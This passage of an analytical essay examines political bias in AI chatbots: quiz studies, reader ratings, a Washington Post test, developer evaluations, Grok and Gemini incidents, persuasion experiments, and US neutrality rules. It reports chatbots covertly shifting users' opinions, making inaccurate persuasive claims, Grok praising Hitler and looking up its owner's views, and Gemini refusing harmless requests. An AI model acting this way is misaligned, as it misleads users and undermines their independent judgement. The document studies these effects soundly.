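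Röttger and colleagues then forced two models to choose an answer and changed only the wording of the request before each statement. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Rewording the request could change either model's scores by more than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test in 2020.

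However, both models stayed on the libertarian left whatever the wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. The direction of the lean therefore seems more reliable than its size. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which covered eight more recent models from Google and Alibaba. They tested each model with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned libertarian left on average, although these details strongly affected their scores.

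A quiz can also make a model look moderate when it isn't. Debevc and colleagues shuffled the answer options, so a model that chose at random, or always took the first option, would score in the center. They warn that the smallest models may have scored near the center because they barely responded to the statements. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) notes that developers train chatbots to say they have no personal opinions, which a quiz counts as neutral even if the chatbot would take a side in a longer conversation.

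The center also differs between countries, so a model in the center of Danish politics could easily look left-wing to an American. Researchers in Denmark tested several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, with a Danish news outlet's quiz for the 2022 general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the models were centrist or left of center, and favored certain parties when asked who to vote for.

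### Asking readers

Researchers can test for political bias without quizzes by having people judge chatbots' ordinary answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions about American politics. They removed the models' names and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased toward Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

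Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which they couldn't on average distinguish from neutral. xAI's models came second, even though the company advertises unbiased answers. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in seven companies' models.

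One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer was yes, because abolition "promotes fairness" and gives people a second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and readers rated it left-leaning. People could agree on every fact in the answer and still disagree with its conclusion.

Democrats noticed a lean toward their own party, which makes the result harder to dismiss as Republican grievance. But readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant, and these readers were all American. The researchers reduced the first problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values. They also told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were measuring how users perceive the models, "not assess[ing] the motivations of AI companies", so their study can't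 support a claim that OpenAI wanted to help Democrats.

They found that a short instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted, and readers also considered those answers better. A developer that knows its chatbot leans politically and does nothing therefore can't easily argue that fixing this would have required rebuilding the model, since one paragraph in the system prompt might have helped.

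*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. This time readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, although Musk has long complained about "woke" AI.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published an article by Schaul on a test that built on this study. The newspaper asked six chatbots researcher-designed questions on subjects such as health care, taxes on the wealthy and the Electoral College. It turned off personalization, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The results below come from accounts of the test in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

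| Model | Left-leaning arguments only | Both | Right-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The answers on affirmative action for racial minorities illustrate the categories. *“소수인종 우대 어떻게 생각해?”…챗GPT·제미나이 답변, 이렇게 달랐다* (황, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said such policies should continue, with clear goals and regular reviews, because they can reduce unfair barriers. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, said that merit should come first. Claude and Gemini explained that supporters want to correct past inequality and increase diversity, while opponents think the policies create new unfairness and undermine merit.

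ChatGPT's 3 percent was a single answer, so the test must have had about 30 questions. Claude and Grok therefore differed by only one left-leaning answer, too small a difference to rank them by.

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer, whereas Grok gave only one side nearly three-quarters of the time, and its left-leaning and right-leaning answers roughly canceled out across the whole test. That overall balance doesn't help someone who asks only one question. Claude was more likely than Grok to give both sides in an answer, although it never gave a purely right-leaning one.

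The 30-word limit probably made the answers more one-sided, because it is hard to fit two positions and their reasons into so few words. But Gemini almost always managed to, so the limit can't explain all of ChatGPT's result.

A one-sided answer can be reasonable. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, saying that conquest could strengthen the American economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a chatbot would have to distort the facts to defend them. That is a reasonable defense of the five chatbots that gave no argument for conquest, but a poor one of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which both argued against the death penalty even though most Americans have supported it for decades. That support suggests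 the public has a real disagreement about values that the chatbots could have explained, whether or not the majority is right.

Comparing these results with the readers' ratings can be misleading. Readers in 2025 saw DeepSeek's models as roughly neutral, yet a year later a DeepSeek model gave only left-leaning arguments on 70 percent of the Post's questions. The model and the method had both changed, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek moved left.

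Another test had a different result for Grok. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, as The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported in May. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right. Forum AI also said that 90 percent of answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure covers more than slant, since an answer with the wrong date for a primary election would also count as a failure.

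### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political bias in late 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to that campaign. Both companies reported much less bias than the outside researchers did.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. On immigration, for example, the liberal version complains of "racist border militarization", and the conservative version says that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

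- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying the user's political views
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than the earlier models. Angry liberal prompts made the answers less objective than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

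Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with paired prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as one essay for the Democrats' health care policy and another for the Republicans'. If the model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. On 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

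These results are compatible with the Post's because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic tested whether models argue equally well for either side when asked, while the Post tested what they say when users don't specify a side. A chatbot could score 100 percent on the first test and give only left-leaning answers on the second.

OpenAI's estimate for real conversations looks tiny partly because it counts all of ChatGPT's responses, including recipes and code. If, say, one response in a thousand concerned a political dispute, up to a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, which could reflect a slant in the pages they cite.

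The choice of grader is more contentious. Hall, who advises Meta on unrelated matters, objects that companies are using their own models to decide what counts as biased. A model that acquired a slant in training may fail to detect it. Anthropic partly addressed this by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. But two models can agree because both miss the same slant, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models were poor at predicting which answers people would consider slanted.

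However, model graders don't necessarily make their developers look better. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader that does this could exaggerate a left-wing slant. The same models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles and 2 percent of far-right ones, so they would have been unreliable graders of either.

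Anthropic's ranking of companies also depends on how it set up the models. It tested Claude with a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that this can noticeably change the results. Gemini still came first, so the ranking didn't simply favor Anthropic. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

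### Where a lean could come from

Chatbots' political leanings may come partly from their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled documents used to train three families of open models. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents leaned politically, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of between 1.66 and 2.55. On eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, the positions in the text correlated strongly with those in the models' answers (0.88 on average). But eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that different text would have produced different answers.

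The imbalance was greatest in text for post-training, which developers choose more selectively. In one model's sample conversations, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. The developer may not have wanted a left-leaning model. People who assemble sample conversations are mostly trying to make a chatbot useful, and may not notice the politics of the 2 or 3 percent of examples that have any.

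Debevc and colleagues report that the most common explanation for the lean is that human raters may reward answers that fit their own Western liberal values. *It's the humans, not the data* states a similar conclusion in its title. Sakhawat and colleagues found that commercial models with private weights were more culturally progressive than models anyone can download. This would make sense if the extra post-training of commercial models adds to the lean, but the two groups may differ in many other ways, including their training text.

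Safety rules could also produce a political lean that nobody intended. A company that trains its chatbot not to demean immigrants may make it reluctant to argue for deporting them, even though the company has no position on deportation. To measure this effect, researchers would need two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training.

Sometimes the facts favor one side. A chatbot that attributes global warming to human activity agrees with Democrats more often than with Republicans, but it would be a worse chatbot if it took a position halfway between them. Hall gives an example of excessive balance from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more and it replied that each person must decide. Google quickly corrected this. Facts explain a lean on affirmative action or the death penalty much less well, because people can accept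 the same evidence on these issues and still disagree.

A chatbot could lean left for any of these reasons even if its developer didn't want it to, or tried to prevent it. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude in training for answers that match a list of traits, which include respecting both traditional and progressive values and not being identifiable as liberal or conservative. Anthropic is steering Claude toward what the company considers the middle, and the Post's results suggest that the company has only partly succeeded.

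### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini image generator is a clearer case of steering that went wrong. In February 2024, users asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and of America's founding fathers, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said that because people all over the world use Gemini, the company had tuned it to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. He said Google had failed to allow for requests where a range was obviously wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, he added, and was refusing harmless requests.

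Google thus admitted that it deliberately made the people in its pictures more varied, but not that it intended the results. Many conservatives consider such variety a political goal, while Google presented it as good service. Google had no apparent reason to want anyone to believe that the German army of 1943 was racially diverse. The pictures were false, but the evidence suggests that Google applied a preference badly rather than tried to rewrite history.

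### Grok and its owner

After Grok's comments about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI said that someone had violated company policy on May 14 by changing the system prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

This is strong evidence of steering, because the company described both the change and its purpose. It is less clear whose viewpoint the change reflected. Critics suspected Musk because he had made similar claims about the persecution of white South Africans, but that doesn't prove he ordered the change. If an employee acted alone, as the word "unauthorized" implies, the viewpoint was the employee's rather than the company's.

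On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized a few days later and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. It said the update had made Grok imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. One of the instructions xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The Decoder instead emphasizes xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and the users who provoked the chatbot.

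Somebody at xAI decided to make Grok blunter. The steering was somewhat political, since the wording shows whom they expected Grok to offend. But Grok's praise for Hitler embarrassed the company and served no plan that anyone has identified, so it was more likely an unintended result of the steering than its aim.

Later that week, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. Willison reproduced the behavior but found nothing in the system prompt that called for it. He guessed that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his opinion mattered. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. The company said it had changed the instructions to stop this.

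If that account is right, this was an absorbed viewpoint, even though it was the owner's own.

The Decoder concludes that someone probably steered Grok again in 2026, citing an exclusively right-leaning answer about transgender rights in the Post's test that matched Musk's public position. This is weak evidence, because about ten of Grok's answers leaned only to the right, and Musk has expressed so many opinions that some of those answers would match his by chance. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* offers better evidence. It gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. A change in one company's product suggests a decision at that company more strongly than a single answer does, though it doesn't show what the decision was.

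Gab has been much more open than xAI about its chatbot's politics, saying it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Yet half of Arya's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab evidently tried to steer its chatbot to the right and mostly failed, at least on these questions.

| Evidence | Does it show a slant? | Does it show steering? |
|---|---|---|
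| Readers' ratings, 2025 | Yes, as Americans perceive it | No |
| Washington Post test, 2026 | Yes, in very short answers | No |
| Claude's published traits | No | Yes, toward balance |
| Google's account of Gemini's pictures | Not on questions of policy | Yes, toward showing varied people |
| Grok's "white genocide" comments | Yes, on one subject | Yes, though xAI called the change unauthorized |
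| Grok's praise for Hitler | Yes, toward extremism | Yes, toward bluntness |
| Grok's searches for Musk's views | Yes, toward its owner | No, if xAI's account is right |
| Gab's description of Arya | No, and tests found the opposite lean | Yes, toward conservatism |

### Complaints from the right and the left

Partisan critics often treat a slant as proof of steering. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, complained in March that five chatbots had cited 20 "leftist" sources and only three from right of center. The group applied its own labels, and its left-wing sources included the Washington Post and the public broadcaster PBS as well as the World Socialist Web Site. Counting PBS as centrist would reduce the imbalance. Even a fair count would measure which sources the chatbots cited rather than which views they expressed. FDD's count of state-aligned media has the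 same weakness.

The group also pointed out that Anthropic had hired people from the Biden administration and taken money from Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor. Critics on the left make a similar argument about Grok, citing Musk's politics and his stated wish to bring the chatbot closer to his own views. Musk's statement is the stronger evidence because it concerns what the chatbot should say, whereas an investor may never have mentioned the subject. But both arguments show only that someone had a motive to bias a chatbot.

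xAI's account of Grok's instructions in May 2025 is direct evidence of steering, and nothing comparable shows that Anthropic pushed Claude to the left. That difference comes from the record of each company, and it would have to be the same verdict if their owners exchanged political parties.

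## Do slanted answers change what people believe?

Experiments since 2023 suggest that slanted chatbot answers change people's minds, at least for a while, and that many people don't notice. Whether this affects if we should call the answers propaganda depends on whether propaganda has to change minds, since a chatbot can be slanted, or have an owner who wants it to be, without persuading anyone.

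### Does propaganda have to succeed?

Suppose an air force drops a million misleading leaflets and the wind carries them all out to sea. Jowett and O'Donnell, like Marlin, define propaganda as an attempt, and Ross requires only an intention to persuade, so all of them could call the leaflets propaganda. Hyska's condition concerns what a message does to people's capacity to act together, so she would have to call the leaflets a failed attempt at propaganda. Ordinary English seems to favor calling them propaganda, since "the propaganda failed" makes sense but "she persuaded him, but he wasn't convinced" doesn't.

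Propaganda may also succeed without persuading anyone. Syrian broadcasts that convinced nobody of al-Asad's popularity may still have discouraged resistance, and a survey of what Syrians believed about him would not have measured that effect.

The moral complaint about propaganda depends more on its influence. The leaflets are a reason to think badly of the air force, but nobody needs protection from them. Influence matters even more with an absorbed viewpoint, because nobody was trying to persuade anyone. If the viewpoint had no effect on users, critics could still call the chatbot inaccurate, but they would have little else to complain about.

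### Slants that nobody announced

In the experiments closest to the disputed cases, the participants don't know about the slant. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while the third was a neutral control. Participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), before and after asking the chatbot about them.

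The slanted versions moved opinions in their own direction in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version. For example, when Democrats discussed a conservative policy with the conservative version, their odds of a more conservative change were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral one. Two of the three exceptions involved liberal policies. The neutral version alone made supporters of both parties more favorable to these policies, which left little room for the liberal version to have a larger effect.

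The participants then played a mayor dividing money among four departments, and could revise their budgets after discussing them with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

Few of these people wanted political guidance on the obscure topics. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 percent asked for the chatbot's opinion. In the budget task, the three versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values, but the conservative version emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized a more equitable society. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*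 (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of framing on its own, with 336 people deciding whether to change American defense spending. People whose chatbot framed the choice in terms of particular values changed their budgets significantly more than people with a neutral chatbot.

In both experiments, somebody had deliberately slanted the chatbot. A Yale University study instead showed people the summaries that popular chatbots write when asked about historical events. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) reports that the summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had designed them to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the shift as subtle and reports that it occurred even when the information was accurate. This is the best evidence that a viewpoint a chatbot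 has absorbed can influence people.

A slant can also enter the user's own writing. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others got suggestions for continuing their sentences from an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that secretly favored one side.

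People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favor. In a later survey, 45 percent of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The shift was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Since the researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, they could only compare groups, not track how each person changed.

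Most participants called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed it was one-sided, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

Some of the same researchers repeated the test on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

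### Chatbots told to persuade

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can change people's views when it openly tries to persuade them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 participants rated their preferences on a 100-point scale two months before the 2024 election.

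The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the one supporting Trump moved Harris voters 1.51 points toward him, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. The first shift was about four times the effect of television advertising in earlier elections. The shifts were larger, about ten points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. American voters may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about Trump.

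The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), concerned policies rather than candidates. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with a model that was trying to convince them of it. On average, their agreement was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

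An average rise of ten points could come from everybody moving from 45 to 55 or from a few people moving much further, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten switched sides.

These experiments didn't compare chatbots with human persuaders, so in 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against several kinds of people, including debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants typed to a partner for a median of 14 minutes about one of ten British policies, without being told whether the partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The debaters, four of them world champions, could prepare in advance, and the most persuasive won cash prizes.

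| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The researchers also tested whether people would act, by giving each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. This matters to Hyska, Ellul and Wimberly, who care about what propaganda makes people do, although giving a few more pence to a children's charity is a much smaller step than joining or abandoning a political movement.

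### Facts, personal details and trust

The persuasion studies suggest that chatbots are persuasive mainly because of the number of factual claims they make. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned strategies to the models. Simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement.

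In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by holding the AI to the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and needed about a minute and a half, while the AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from volume, although the limit also made the AI slightly less enjoyable to talk to, which may have contributed to the result.

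Personalization mattered much less, though many people fear that chatbots will use personal data to exploit each user's weaknesses. In the 2025 experiments, giving models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training them on data that included age, gender and party, added only 0.43 points on average. This result covers only the details the researchers supplied, so personalization could matter more for a chatbot that has talked with someone for years.

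The hidden slants may have worked because people trusted a source that seemed neutral. In the writing experiment, 84 percent of people who agreed with the assistant considered it knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those who disagreed with it said that it wasn't. But a source doesn't have to seem neutral to persuade people. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still changed their views. No experiment here tested how much apparent neutrality adds by giving people the same slanted answers under a neutral label and a partisan one.

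### Persuasion that uses false claims

A chatbot that has to state many facts may run out of true ones. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

The false claims don't seem to have been what convinced people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation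 (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

Errors may also favor one side. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two studies, notes that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when they supported right-wing positions, even when instructed to remain truthful. A developer that asks its chatbot to argue for both parties could therefore unintentionally mislead users about one more than the other.

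### Does this bypass reason?

People who change their minds because they have heard evidence seem to have been persuaded in the ordinary way. Facts worked better than appeals to values, and the AI had somewhat more trouble persuading people who already knew more about an issue, at least compared with human persuaders. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbots succeeded by stirring emotions, and they count against calling the conversations propaganda under Marlin's definition or Stanley's.

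But a large number of facts can influence people who don't weigh each one, as Ellul thought masses of statistics did. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. They say it's also possible that each claim persuades a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. Their data can't distinguish among these explanations. If people had barely thought about the AI's arguments, its effect would probably have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, but it didn't.

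Even someone who accepted false claims may have reasoned well, since nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. On Ross's account, the fault is then in the message. The same applies if every claim is true but the chatbot gave only those that favor one side. A jury that hears only the prosecution can reason carefully about everything it hears and still convict an innocent person.

Whether a one-sided message misleads depends partly on what the listener expects. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an advocate, so they had no reason to assume it would mention its candidate's faults. Fisher and colleagues' participants could reasonably expect a chatbot explaining covenant marriage to mention the main objections. By Grice's principle, the same list of true facts could therefore be fair advocacy from the first chatbot and misleading from the second. A chatbot that presents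 a mandated or favored viewpoint as ordinary information resembles the second.

Whether people can hear other views also matters. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes a democratic ideal in which people yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". This works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. A voter who talks to one candidate's chatbot can also talk to the other's, but switching chatbots doesn't help in a country where every chatbot must protect the same position.

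The writing assistants are a stronger case of influence that bypasses reason. Jakesch and colleagues found the difference in people's posts from the first sentence, whereas the posts should have become more one-sided toward the end if the assistants' arguments had gradually convinced people. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed attitudes more than reading the same kind of argument did. One explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their opinions from their behavior. Someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that she likes it. The suggestions may also have brought reasons to mind as people were deciding what to say, in which case reason played a larger part.

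### Months of use

All these effects come from short sessions with people who agreed to take part, nearly all of them for pay. Paid participants have little to do but read the chatbot's replies, while ordinary users can close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, because long conversations full of facts were the most persuasive and may be the hardest to get people to have outside a study.

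Most of the effect also fades. About a third of it remained more than a month after the conversations in Lin and colleagues' study, and between 36 and 42 percent remained after a month in the 2025 British study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Another group received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, and having talked to the AI no longer made a detectable difference to what they gave.

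But someone who uses a slanted chatbot every day sees slanted answers repeatedly. Repetition could maintain the effect or strengthen it, or people could get used to the chatbot's politics and ignore them. The 2026 study leaves this question to future research, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate changes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence from outside politics. People judged whether groups of 12 faces looked mostly sad or mostly happy, and saw a biased AI's answer for each of 300 groups. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answers about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. The effect may be weaker in politics, because people have more reasons to resist a wrong answer about abortion than one about a face.

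News media provide better evidence of the effects of long exposure. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3 and 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. But Fox viewers chose a channel with opinionated hosts, while chatbot users may ask about politics only occasionally.

Most of the experiments also used stronger slants than ordinary products have. On the Political Compass Test, Fisher and colleagues' liberal chatbot took a position on every statement, while their conservative one declined to answer only 6 percent and their neutral one declined 76 percent. A chatbot that usually gives both sides and sometimes omits one would probably have less influence, so the experiments are better evidence of what a determined government or owner could achieve than of how much mild slants affect people now.

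A chatbot can also influence people without converting them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to make 1,968 people either more or less sure of views they already held. It succeeded only in making them less sure. That might be enough for a government that wants its critics to stay at home.

### Warnings and knowledge of AI

Telling people about the slant has worked poorly. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the writing assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterward. She said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions, which surprised the team because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that labeling messages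 as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive either, but such labels don't disclose political slant.

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of people with a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the test of warnings because the researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias, and people may have noticed it because the chatbot had pushed them hard. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from noticing.

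Knowing about AI may protect people slightly from being influenced by slanted chatbots. Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether they knew more about AI than most people. On conservative policies, Democrats who said yes were less influenced, and two of the budget results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. The researchers recommend teaching people about AI, but they call this finding correlational. People who say they know a lot about AI may be more confident and therefore harder to persuade on any subject. A better test would teach a randomly chosen half of the participants how developers steer chatbots, then have everyone use the same slanted chatbot.

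## Is a government demand for neutral chatbots also a mandated viewpoint?

The Trump administration says it wants chatbots to be truthful and politically neutral, and it has used government contracts and consumer protection law to push for this. A rule requiring neutrality could still mandate a viewpoint, because somebody has to decide which answers are neutral, and under these rules that person may be a government official.

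### Rules for the chatbots that agencies buy

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas".

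The order also names five ideas that the administration objects to, all associated with the political left: critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, cite this list as evidence that the administration is not seeking neutrality in general.

On December 11, 2025, the president's budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies how to carry out the order. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending them. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. A company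 that resells another developer's model may have to disclose the system prompts, filters and other controls it has added. National security systems are exempt, but the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

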